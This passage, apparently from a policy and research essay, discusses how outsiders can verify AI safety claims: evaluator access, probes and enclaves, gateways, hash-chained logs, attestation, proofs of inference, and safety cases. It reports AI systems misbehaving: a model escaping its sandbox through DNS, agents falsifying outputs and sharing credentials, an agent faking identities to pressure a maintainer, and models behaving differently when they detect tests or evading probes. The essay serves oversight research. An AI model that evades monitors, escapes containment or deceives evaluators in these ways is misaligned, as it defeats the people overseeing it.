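Payment alone is a weaker objection, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. US law addresses that conflict of interest partly by barring those accountants from selling many other services to the same client, which is close to the request in the open letter. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

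According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse a contract, but it still needs access. Of the 22 assessments on its list, the only three without company involvement are of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release their weights publicly. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings about a closed model risks not being invited to assess the next one.

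Conflicts of interest matter most when readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. If Accenture reported that a log was complete and METR could repeat the check, it would hardly matter who had paid Accenture. A second evaluator can't confirm a verdict that risk is "low" in the same way, because that verdict depends on judgement.

### More access, less published evidence

Three METR reviews of Anthropic from autumn 2026 show how access and publication can conflict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal report and call it relatively lightweight. The other two drew on extensive private data.

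| Subject of the review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (20 October) | The internal risk report | Anything, and it could veto publication | Nothing |
| Risks from automated research (5 November) | A private version of the risk report and other internal data | Any non-public information | Some material, with the important removals described |
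| How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (5 November) | Extensive internal data | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The deeper access produced sharper findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Readers could hardly have reached the second conclusion from the public risk report alone.

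But readers can't check it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. This is Cotra's concern about opaque judgement, that a field can't develop standards from conclusions whose grounds stay private.

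The terms also differ from those Anthropic announced in October, when CNA reported that removals would be limited to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. According to the November reviews, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The reviews may have had separate terms. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material, and it did so. Without that disclosure, readers would have assumed that the published evidence was METR's whole case.

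### The case for white-box access

Evaluators embedded in a company may be able to read its documents and talk to its staff but not experiment on a model's activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that evaluators need to run such experiments because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Its best evidence is an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3, an older reasoning model. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing reasoning about being evaluated raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model therefore behaved better when its chain of thought mentioned being evaluated, which no one could have discovered with only black-box access.

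Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. The second figure calls for more caution because it is so low that a false-alarm rate of about 6% would be enough to produce it without any hidden awareness.

Apollo asks for four things:

- The full chain of thought, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards.
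- The model's intermediate activations.
- An interface for turning down the internal signal that the model is in a test, wherever the developer has built one for itself.
- Parity, meaning that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

Parity is the most practical of these rules. A regulator could enforce it by comparing the access a developer uses itself with the access it gives outside auditors, without first deciding which methods work. Apollo suggests that the EU could do this through guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access. One weakness is that a developer that never examined its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them.

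Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from such rules, so its argument deserves close scrutiny. The argument is weaker where it claims that signals in a model's activations are harder to suppress through training than signals in its outputs. Gupta and Jenner have trained a model to deceive while keeping a probe's score low, and in auditing games, tools that only read a model's internals have often added little to good prompting. The argument is stronger for interventions, such as suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested and then repeating the test, because the evaluator measures a change in behaviour and doesn't have to trust a reading of the model's internals.

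Models that recognise a test can also behave worse in it than they do in real use. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about how they will be judged, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. OpenAI could establish this only because it had records of real use, and evaluators who asked for activations but not those records would miss some of the best evidence available.

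### Security and trade secrets

Anthropic gives two reasons for not simply publishing its evidence. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training.

The security worry is reasonable, because every organisation with deep access is another target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR had for using publicly available models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The methods are sensitive too. Seth and Sankarapu point out that an attacker can learn what to disable from an experiment that locates the parts of a model responsible for refusing dangerous requests.

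Evaluators who use the developer's computers on its premises don't hold a copy of the weights that they could lose. Apollo also expects that sensitive tests could run in isolated environments, though it leaves the technical details to future research.

Trade secrets are harder to protect in this way, because an evaluator working in an isolated room can still learn how a company trains its models, and the evaluator's next client may be a competitor. Confidentiality agreements can address that risk, but publishing the findings is harder, because the evidence that best supports a conclusion may also be what a competitor would most like to read. A partial remedy is to let a second evaluator, under the same agreement, examine the evidence removed from the published report and say whether it supports the same conclusion. The public still couldn't verify the conclusion, but would learn how much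 the first result depended on one team's judgement.

### A pilot for evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that outsiders check internal evidence in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights hidden from the verifier. Their example is a claim that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons.

1. The developer states the claim in a form that the verifier can decide on test prompts the developer hasn't seen.
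2. Along with ordinary refusal rates, it supplies three lines of evidence. A probe predicts from the activations whether a prompt asks for such help. A patching experiment identifies components whose removal makes refusals less frequent. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe's direction, or the circuit, emerged during that training.
3. The verifier or another independent body fixes minimum results in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, removing the components must reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference must be positive.
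4. The verifier reproduces each result inside the enclave with the developer's published code and logs any deviation.
5. Both sides work within a fixed computing budget, for example one day on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI.
6. The verifier publishes the outcome, whether it reproduced all, some or none of the evidence.

Publishing every outcome would improve on METR's spring pilot, which let companies withdraw without readers knowing. Setting the minimum results outside the contract also stops a developer from seeking out a lenient verifier. The computing budget limits how long a verifier can search for something embarrassing, which protects developers but would also limit a search for hidden objectives.

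### What the pilot would verify

The first step excludes claim 6. A verifier can use test prompts to decide whether "the model refuses these requests" is true, but not whether "the model has no hidden objective" is true. Seth and Sankarapu exclude claims of the second kind unless someone can restate them in testable form. Yet hidden objectives are their main reason for wanting internal evidence, and they accept that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims. For the refusal claim, internal evidence could at most add confidence that the model will still refuse when the requests are reworded.

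The minimum results are also less demanding than they look. If the probe's scores for the two kinds of prompt followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only half the dangerous prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The 0.95 figure comes from the deception probes of early 2025, several of which did badly when later researchers tested them for specific confusions.

A different problem with the patching threshold is that smaller effects pass it when a model behaves more consistently. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between batches of prompts. If removing a component lowered refusals to 95%, that effect would pass the threshold, even though almost all the refusals would remain.

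Requiring only a positive difference from the third line is weaker still, since random variation alone would produce one about half the time. A probe for requests about biological weapons might work just as well before safety training as after, because a model can learn to recognise the subject from ordinary text. A good refusal mechanism could fail the comparison if the developer relied on that probe.

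Reproducing a result guards against fabrication, but it doesn't reveal mistakes in the method. For example, a verifier who ran the original code for the early deception probes in an enclave would have got the same inflated recall that Cooney and colleagues later corrected.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their proposal might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another, which they call the strongest objection to it. They also warn against treating "the probe reproduced" as if it meant "the property is verified". They answer that agreement between three different methods is worth more than any one of them. That is true to the extent that the methods can fail separately. If all the dangerous prompts share some giveaway phrase, the probe and the patching experiment could both respond to the phrase, and their agreement would be weak evidence. A developer could also train a model to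 have a tidy internal signal that passes the test without controlling what the model does in use.

So the pilot would verify a measurement, but not whether the measurement tracks the property. Testing that would require running the protocol on models with known faults, including some trained to hide those faults, and counting the errors. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if such pilots failed to separate aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones better than good behavioural tests do.

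Model size further limits audits in enclaves. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments could run in enclaves today on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full patching on models with 405 billion weights or more isn't yet practical, because the overhead in current enclaves is prohibitive. The comparison with the model before safety training also requires weights that developers have competitive reasons to withhold. A developer could run the pilot on a smaller relative of its main model, but success there wouldn't guarantee success on the main model. For now, the realistic alternative for the largest models is to have an evaluator work on the developer's own machines and trust the developer to supply the right model.

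Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a submission under the EU's AI Act could include a certificate from a 72-hour enclave audit. That seems achievable for a narrow claim about a mid-sized model. Regulators would have to state on the certificate which claim it covered, or buyers would probably take it to mean that the model was safe in general.

### Which of the six claims deeper access helps with

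| Claim about the coding agent | What deeper access adds |
|---|---|
| 1. It cannot reach the payment system | Almost nothing from the model's developer, since the customer controls the permissions |
| 2. A log records every action | A second record to compare with the log, if the developer keeps one |
| 3. It completes a stated share of tasks | The full chain of thought, which can reveal forbidden shortcuts |
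| 4. It causes serious harm in fewer than one task in 100,000 | Records of real use, tests of the monitoring, and ways to suppress recognition of tests |
| 5. Its stated reasons are the ones that moved it | The exact model version, so that an auditor can remove the stated reason and run the task again |
| 6. It has no objective it hides | Training data to search, and permission to plant faults in copies of the model |

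Claim 4 probably gains the most. Supporting it takes about 300,000 clean tasks, and real use supplies many of them without the artificial cues of a test. An auditor who had shown that monitoring catches 80% of serious harms would need about 375,000 tasks without an alarm to reach the same 95% confidence. The tasks would have to come from the current version of the agent, used roughly as the customer uses it.

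For claim 5, an auditor with access to the exact model version can test a stated reason by experiment even after the supplier has moved its customers to a newer model.

Deeper access does not make claim 6 verifiable, since even an auditor working on site with the weights and activations has no search method with a known detection rate. Of the kinds of access that evaluators ask for, permission to fine-tune copies of the model would help most, because an auditor needs it to plant faults in the copies and measure how often a search finds them.

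## Checking permissions, records and computation instead of internals

A company that buys the coding agent will probably never get the access that outside auditors ask for. It can still limit what the agent can reach, record what the agent does and check which model is running. People wrote the software that does this, so an engineer can inspect and test it without understanding the model.

### Enforced permissions

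The software that carries out a model's commands can also block them. Suppose every request from the coding agent passes through one program, a gateway, which refuses anything that isn't on a list. To verify claim 1, that the agent cannot reach the payment system, an auditor would:

1. list the routes to the payment system, including network connections, stored passwords, other agents with wider permissions, and code that the payment system will later run;
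2. check that the gateway's rules close each route;
3. try each route from the agent's account and confirm that it fails.

A simple script can make these attempts, because the gateway applies the same rules no matter who wrote the request. So the result holds even if the model can tell a test from real use.

Permission checks can miss a channel that is not on the list. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up the address behind a website's name. A program can send out a message by asking for the address of a name that contains it, even when ordinary web traffic is blocked. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model that monitors training runs caught the breach, and training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.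 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Hugging Face attack had already shown why the company should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) alone. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

An auditor can estimate how many routes a list is missing by having two teams draw one up separately. Suppose the first team finds 40 routes, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first team has found 80% of the second team's routes, which suggests that its 40 routes are about 80% of the total. That would make about 50 routes, of which the teams have found 46 between them and missed about four. The estimate is too low if some routes are so obscure that neither team would think of them, and a capable agent may search harder than either team.

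Revoking permission can also stop an agent that is already running. OpenAI's Control Room system gives every research task an identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before returning an answer. The Insider reports that output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a task. If Control Room breaks down, frontier models in research can't return any answers until it recovers. An outsider with access could confirm all this by timing when output stops, but so far the figures are OpenAI's own.

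An agent can do harm within its permissions. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit code can introduce a serious fault. A perfect result on claim 1 is therefore only weak evidence for claim 4, that serious harm is rare.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Claim 2 is that a log records every action. Engineers can make later changes to a log detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. Each new fingerprint h covers both the new entry e and the previous fingerprint:

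hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone alters entry 400 of 1,000, every fingerprint from the 400th onwards changes. An outsider who has a copy of the last fingerprint can detect this by recomputing the chain. Whoever controls the log could also recompute the chain after altering an entry, so the company has to send its latest fingerprint to an outsider regularly. If it sends one every hour, nobody can rewrite an entry more than an hour old without being detected.

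According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

Neither measure ensures that log entries are accurate when written. A hash chain would have preserved agents' falsified outputs from the Hugging Face attack. The gateway should therefore write the entries without the agent's help. Even then, an action that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry, so claim 2 depends on the same list of routes as claim 1.

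An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records that other systems keep, such as the code repository's history. If 300 randomly chosen changes from that history all appear in the log, the auditor can estimate by the 3/n rule that the log is missing no more than about 1% of such changes. To support the claim that the log records every action, the auditor would also need to inspect the gateway's design.

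### Agent identifiers

A log is much less useful if nobody can tell which agent made each request. An agent identifier can solve this with a digital signature. The operator gives each agent a secret key, the agent's software signs every request with it, and the receiving system checks the signature against a public register.

A valid signature proves that someone with the key made the request. It doesn't show which model was running, who gave the instructions, or whether another agent had borrowed the key. Borrowing is a realistic possibility, since agents in the Hugging Face attack passed credentials to one another. Identifiers also don't expose an agent that omits its own. When Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, a register of honest agents would not have helped him much.

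On the open web, an agent's maker may have a reason not to identify it, because a shop that recognises an agent can refuse to serve it. Amazon sued over Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, and won a preliminary injunction, which a US appeals court later vacated. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the court held, on the record before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under US computer fraud law. An identifier would be more useful to a court in such a case if it also linked the agent to that user.

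### Hardware attestation

A customer who pays for an audited model needs to know that the supplier is running that model and hasn't replaced it with a cheaper or newer one. Some processors can provide evidence of this, including Nvidia's H100:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor.
2. When the system starts, it computes fingerprints of the software and the model's weights.
3. The customer sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the fingerprints.
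4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and the fingerprints against those of the audited model.

The random number stops the supplier from replaying an old signature. A successful check shows that a genuine processor had loaded the stated software and weights, if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the key. Researchers have extracted such keys from some processors, so the guarantee is weaker when a supplier has both physical control of the machine and a reason to cheat.

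Attestation takes little work even for a very large model, because the fingerprint is the same length whatever the model's size. But a large model runs on many processors, and attestation has to cover all of them. The customer also needs a way to tie each answer to the attested machine, or the supplier could attest one machine and answer from another.

In Han's example of the bank whose supplier updated its credit model between January and July, attestation would have shown that two different models scored the application, but it would not have explained either score.

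### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptography can provide similar evidence without a trusted processor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a type of zero-knowledge proof that lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true, without revealing the data or requiring the auditor to repeat the computation. For inference (running a trained model), the company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights but keeps them secret. With each answer, it proves that weights matching the commitment produce that output from that input.

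The difficulty with cryptographic proofs is the amount of computation they require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares zkLLM, a full proof system, with a faster method that checks only part of the computation. The zkLLM figures are for Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

| | zkLLM | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, then about 0.007 milliseconds for each value revealed |
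| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

If the coding agent called this model 100 times in a task, producing full proofs would take almost 11 hours. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of weights, proving a single call to a model with 405 billion weights would take over six hours.

The faster method avoids most of this work. The company commits to all the intermediate values in the computation, then reveals only those along a path through the network, and the customer checks that they are consistent. A single check could miss cheating elsewhere in the network. But if each check had a 10% chance of catching a substituted model, 29 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. That is good enough to deter a company that answers thousands of requests and would lose a contract if caught, but not to verify a single high-stakes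 decision.

*NanoZK* (2026) splits a full proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once. Each layer's proof includes fingerprints of the values that enter and leave the layer, so the verifier can check that each layer's output matches the next layer's input. Each proof is about 6.9 kB for networks up to 768 numbers wide, which is the width of GPT-2 Small and about a seventh that of Gemma 3 27B.

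Even a free and instant proof would show only that the computation was done correctly. If an agent issued a command to delete a customer database, the proof would show that the committed weights produced that command, but not that the command was sensible, that the documents the agent had read were accurate, or that the model had no hidden objective or backdoor.

The same technique might be more useful for test scores. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the industry to set limits on AI capability, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. *zkLLMPoT* describes proofs that a model with committed weights got a claimed score on stated texts, so in principle outsiders could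 use such proofs to check OpenAI's scores. The proofs wouldn't show that the company had submitted its strongest model. They also wouldn't fix two limitations that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges: perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

### Claims 1 and 2 with all five methods

| Method | Claim 1: the agent cannot reach the payment system | Claim 2: a log records every action |
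|---|---|---|
| Enforced permissions | Direct evidence for each route on the list | Stop actions from bypassing the log on the listed routes |
| Tamper-evident log | Shows attempts that passed through the gateway | Shows that nobody changed old entries |
| Agent identifier | Lets the payment system refuse this agent, if it keeps its own key | Links each entry to an agent |
| Hardware attestation | Shows that the gateway is running the audited rules | Shows that the logging software is the audited version |
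| Proof of inference | Nothing | Shows that a logged command came from the stated model and input |

Attestation is probably more useful here for the gateway than for the model. An engineer can work out what the gateway will do by reading its code, so proof that this code is running is evidence of how the gateway will behave. Proof that a particular set of weights is running is evidence of how the model will behave only as far as someone has tested it.

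The expensive cryptography helps least in verifying these two claims. A company that wants to verify them should start with permissions and a second set of records, which are both available today.

### A rule about what shopping agents do

Legislators can also write rules about conduct that these methods can check. On 11 November 2026 the EU's executive proposed one for agents that buy things, in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 26 covers businesses that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. On first use, the consumer must choose between three settings:

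- confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- confirm only some, according to criteria such as a maximum price;
- let the agent conclude contracts without confirmation.

The consumer can change the setting at any time. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* adds that the business must confirm the choice in a durable form, which gives an investigator a record to compare with later purchases. When the agent asks for confirmation, it must first show basic information such as the price and the seller's identity.

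A stricter rule applies when the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent must then disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy.

Most of this is easy to test. An investigator can set a maximum price of €50, have the agent try to buy 300 items that cost slightly more, and count the purchases made without confirmation. The investigator can also inspect the checkout software if the provider has built the limit into it, but must rely on the test results alone if the provider has only told the model to respect the limit.

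The conflict rule is especially well designed for verification because Article 26 requires evidence only of the payment or the conflict, which contracts and accounts can provide. An investigator would struggle to show that a commission had influenced the model's recommendation, since that is a claim about the model's internal process, like claim 5. Under Article 34, courts and authorities could order a business to disclose evidence of how an online practice works.

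The rule doesn't cover an agent that favours one seller for some other reason, such as a bias in its training data. A consumer may also approve every purchase without reading it. The law firm Bristows, cited by CIOtrends, questions whether a commission paid only after a sale counts as payment for proposing it. William Fry points out that a shop's own assistant might never be able to buy the shop's products autonomously, because the shop always has an interest in the sale. The proposal also doesn't address sellers that manipulate an agent with instructions hidden on a product page, and it leaves the question of who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction to national law. Article 26 doesn't apply to financial services.

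The Act is still a proposal. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) says there is no timeline and that the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

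### Authorising a use, as with surgeons

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad and colleagues argue that decisions about deploying an AI system should rest on external evidence of this kind. They accept that studying a model's internals can reveal faults that tests miss, but they consider it a fallacy to make an explanation of those internals the deciding condition for deployment. Knowing how a model works doesn't establish whether a particular use of it has clear limits, someone responsible for it and a way to stop it.

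They also argue that regulators should authorise specific uses of a model rather than the model as a whole, because its ability varies so much between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial problem correctly. A single decision to license or ban that model would have been either too generous for the managerial problem or too strict for the other tasks.

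The comparison with surgeons is meant to show that societies already authorise people whose thinking they can't inspect. Hospitals and licensing bodies rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability for mistakes, and the power to withdraw a surgeon's permission to practise.

Konrad and colleagues turn this into a six-part standard called Verification Coverage. The right-hand column applies it to an agent that decides on bank loans.

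| Component | Question | Possible evidence for a loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose? | The share of requests that are loan applications of the approved type |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | Comparison with later repayments and expert review |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures after release? | A statistically valid monitoring plan |
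| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | The bank's name in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Response times and results of appeals |
| Revocation readiness | Are there set conditions for withdrawing the agent? | Thresholds, a named decision-maker and the time taken to act |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

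VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A loan agent with five ones and a zero would have an average of 83%, but its overall score is 0, so the bank is not allowed to use it. Excellent accuracy can't make up for having no appeals process. An overall score of 1 only allows the responsible institution to consider the use, which it can still refuse.

This rule is useful because it shows what to repair first, but the scores depend heavily on what counts as "present". Monitoring, for example, is scored by whether a statistically valid plan exists. Such a plan could still miss half of the serious failures, unless the standard also set a minimum detection rate.

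The rule may also be stricter than Konrad and colleagues suggest when they appeal to existing practice. They rated the rules for AI in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component. All five fields have at least one low rating, so none would pass if a low rating counts as a zero. Medicine is rated low on monitoring. Only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US regulator had documents containing a prospective study of how the device performs after release.

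### Where the comparison with surgeons breaks down

Surgeons mostly fail in familiar ways. Hospitals know to look for infections, bleeding and operations on the wrong side of the body, and they have decades of records. But an AI agent can fail in ways nobody thought to monitor, as in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise.

The number of tasks matters too. A surgeon who performs 300 operations a year and seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would harm someone about once every three years on average. An agent that handles 300,000 tasks a day and causes serious harm at the same rate would do so 300 times a day. Copies of an agent also share their weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead many. This makes their mistakes more alike than those of surgeons trained at the same hospital, who share some bad habits.

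Examinations are also better evidence about surgeons than tests are about AI models. A careless surgeon may be more careful in front of an examiner, but colleagues see them at work for years. Millions of people may start using a new model version when it is only a few weeks old.

Konrad and colleagues say that they are comparing institutions, and that AI should not be treated as a human expert. They accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that it is necessary where no other evidence is reliable. Their main reply is that understanding doesn't guarantee control, citing the clinical study of hazard detection.

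But their own rule should then forbid autonomous use wherever a hidden objective could cause grave harm and nobody has a reliable way to detect one, because verifier strength should be zero there. They don't spell this out. They do reach this result for areas of work where no one can check the outputs, and would still allow the AI to advise a named person who makes the decision. The same reasoning should apply when people can check ordinary outputs but not the failure that matters most.

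The comparison therefore works fairly well for a loan agent that can read applications and return a score, because its permissions limit what can go wrong, but it works badly for a general agent with internet access and permission to run code. Authorising such an agent for "software maintenance" restricts what it can do only if its permissions are restricted to match.

### Safety cases

When one type of evidence isn't enough, a safety case can combine several in a single argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them too.

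A safety case for the coding agent might begin with the claim that the agent is safe enough to maintain the company's software for the next three months. Four narrower claims could support this: the agent can't reach the payment system, the log would reveal serious misuse, staff can stop the agent within a minute, and they can restore anything it deletes. Each needs its own evidence. None depends on claim 6, that the agent has no hidden objective, although such an objective might make the agent try harder to reach the payment system or hide misuse from the log.

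Setting out the argument lets a critic challenge a particular step and shows how quickly doubts accumulate. If the conclusion needs all four claims, and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

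OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training cover the training data and grading, containment, monitoring, and how to investigate incidents. They also say developers should measure how often a model recognises tests, and set levels at which they would block the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

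An outsider could use records to check the vetoes and automatic pauses, but the measurements of alignment are much harder to check, for the same reasons as any behavioural test. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted developers to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would make incident counts more informative, because a well-contained model with bad tendencies would no longer have a clean record.

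The guidelines don't cover deployment, but by 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was reviewing safety before models moved to each new stage. Control Room enforces part of this by requiring an approved safety justification for every task in which a model acts as an agent. Software can check that an approval exists, but people still have to judge whether the argument behind it is sound. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will assess four claims of the kind such an argument needs, such as that training did not reward models for subverting their developers.

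OpenAI has since suggested that all companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before any model passes an agreed capability threshold. According to InfoCom, the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce this or what role governments would play.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal would replace much of the argument in a safety case with a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a research programme with three components:

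- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

Alessandro Abate, who now advises the EU's AI Office, is one of the people behind this approach. Unlike formal verification of a network alone, it involves proving claims about consequences in the world, and an independent program can check the finished proof even if an untrusted AI system found it. The system being verified wouldn't have to be a language model. Engineers could have an AI write a simple controller and then prove things about the controller.

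The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for a general agent. Such a model would have to predict how a maintainer responds to a message, or what a stranger's software does with a changed file. Suppose a proof shows that, according to the world model, the chance of serious harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. Without further evidence about what happens in that case, the overall upper limit on the chance of serious harm is only about 1%.

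Defenders can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can include many hypotheses about how the world works, allow for the worst case where knowledge is poor, and cover only a narrow activity. This is a good reply for machines that interact with the world in a few well-understood ways. Similarly, engineers could describe the connections and rules of the gateway in front of the payment system precisely enough to prove that it never forwards a payment request from the agent's account. Such a proof would strengthen claim 1, but it would still depend on the description including every connection, which an engineer would have to check against the actual network.
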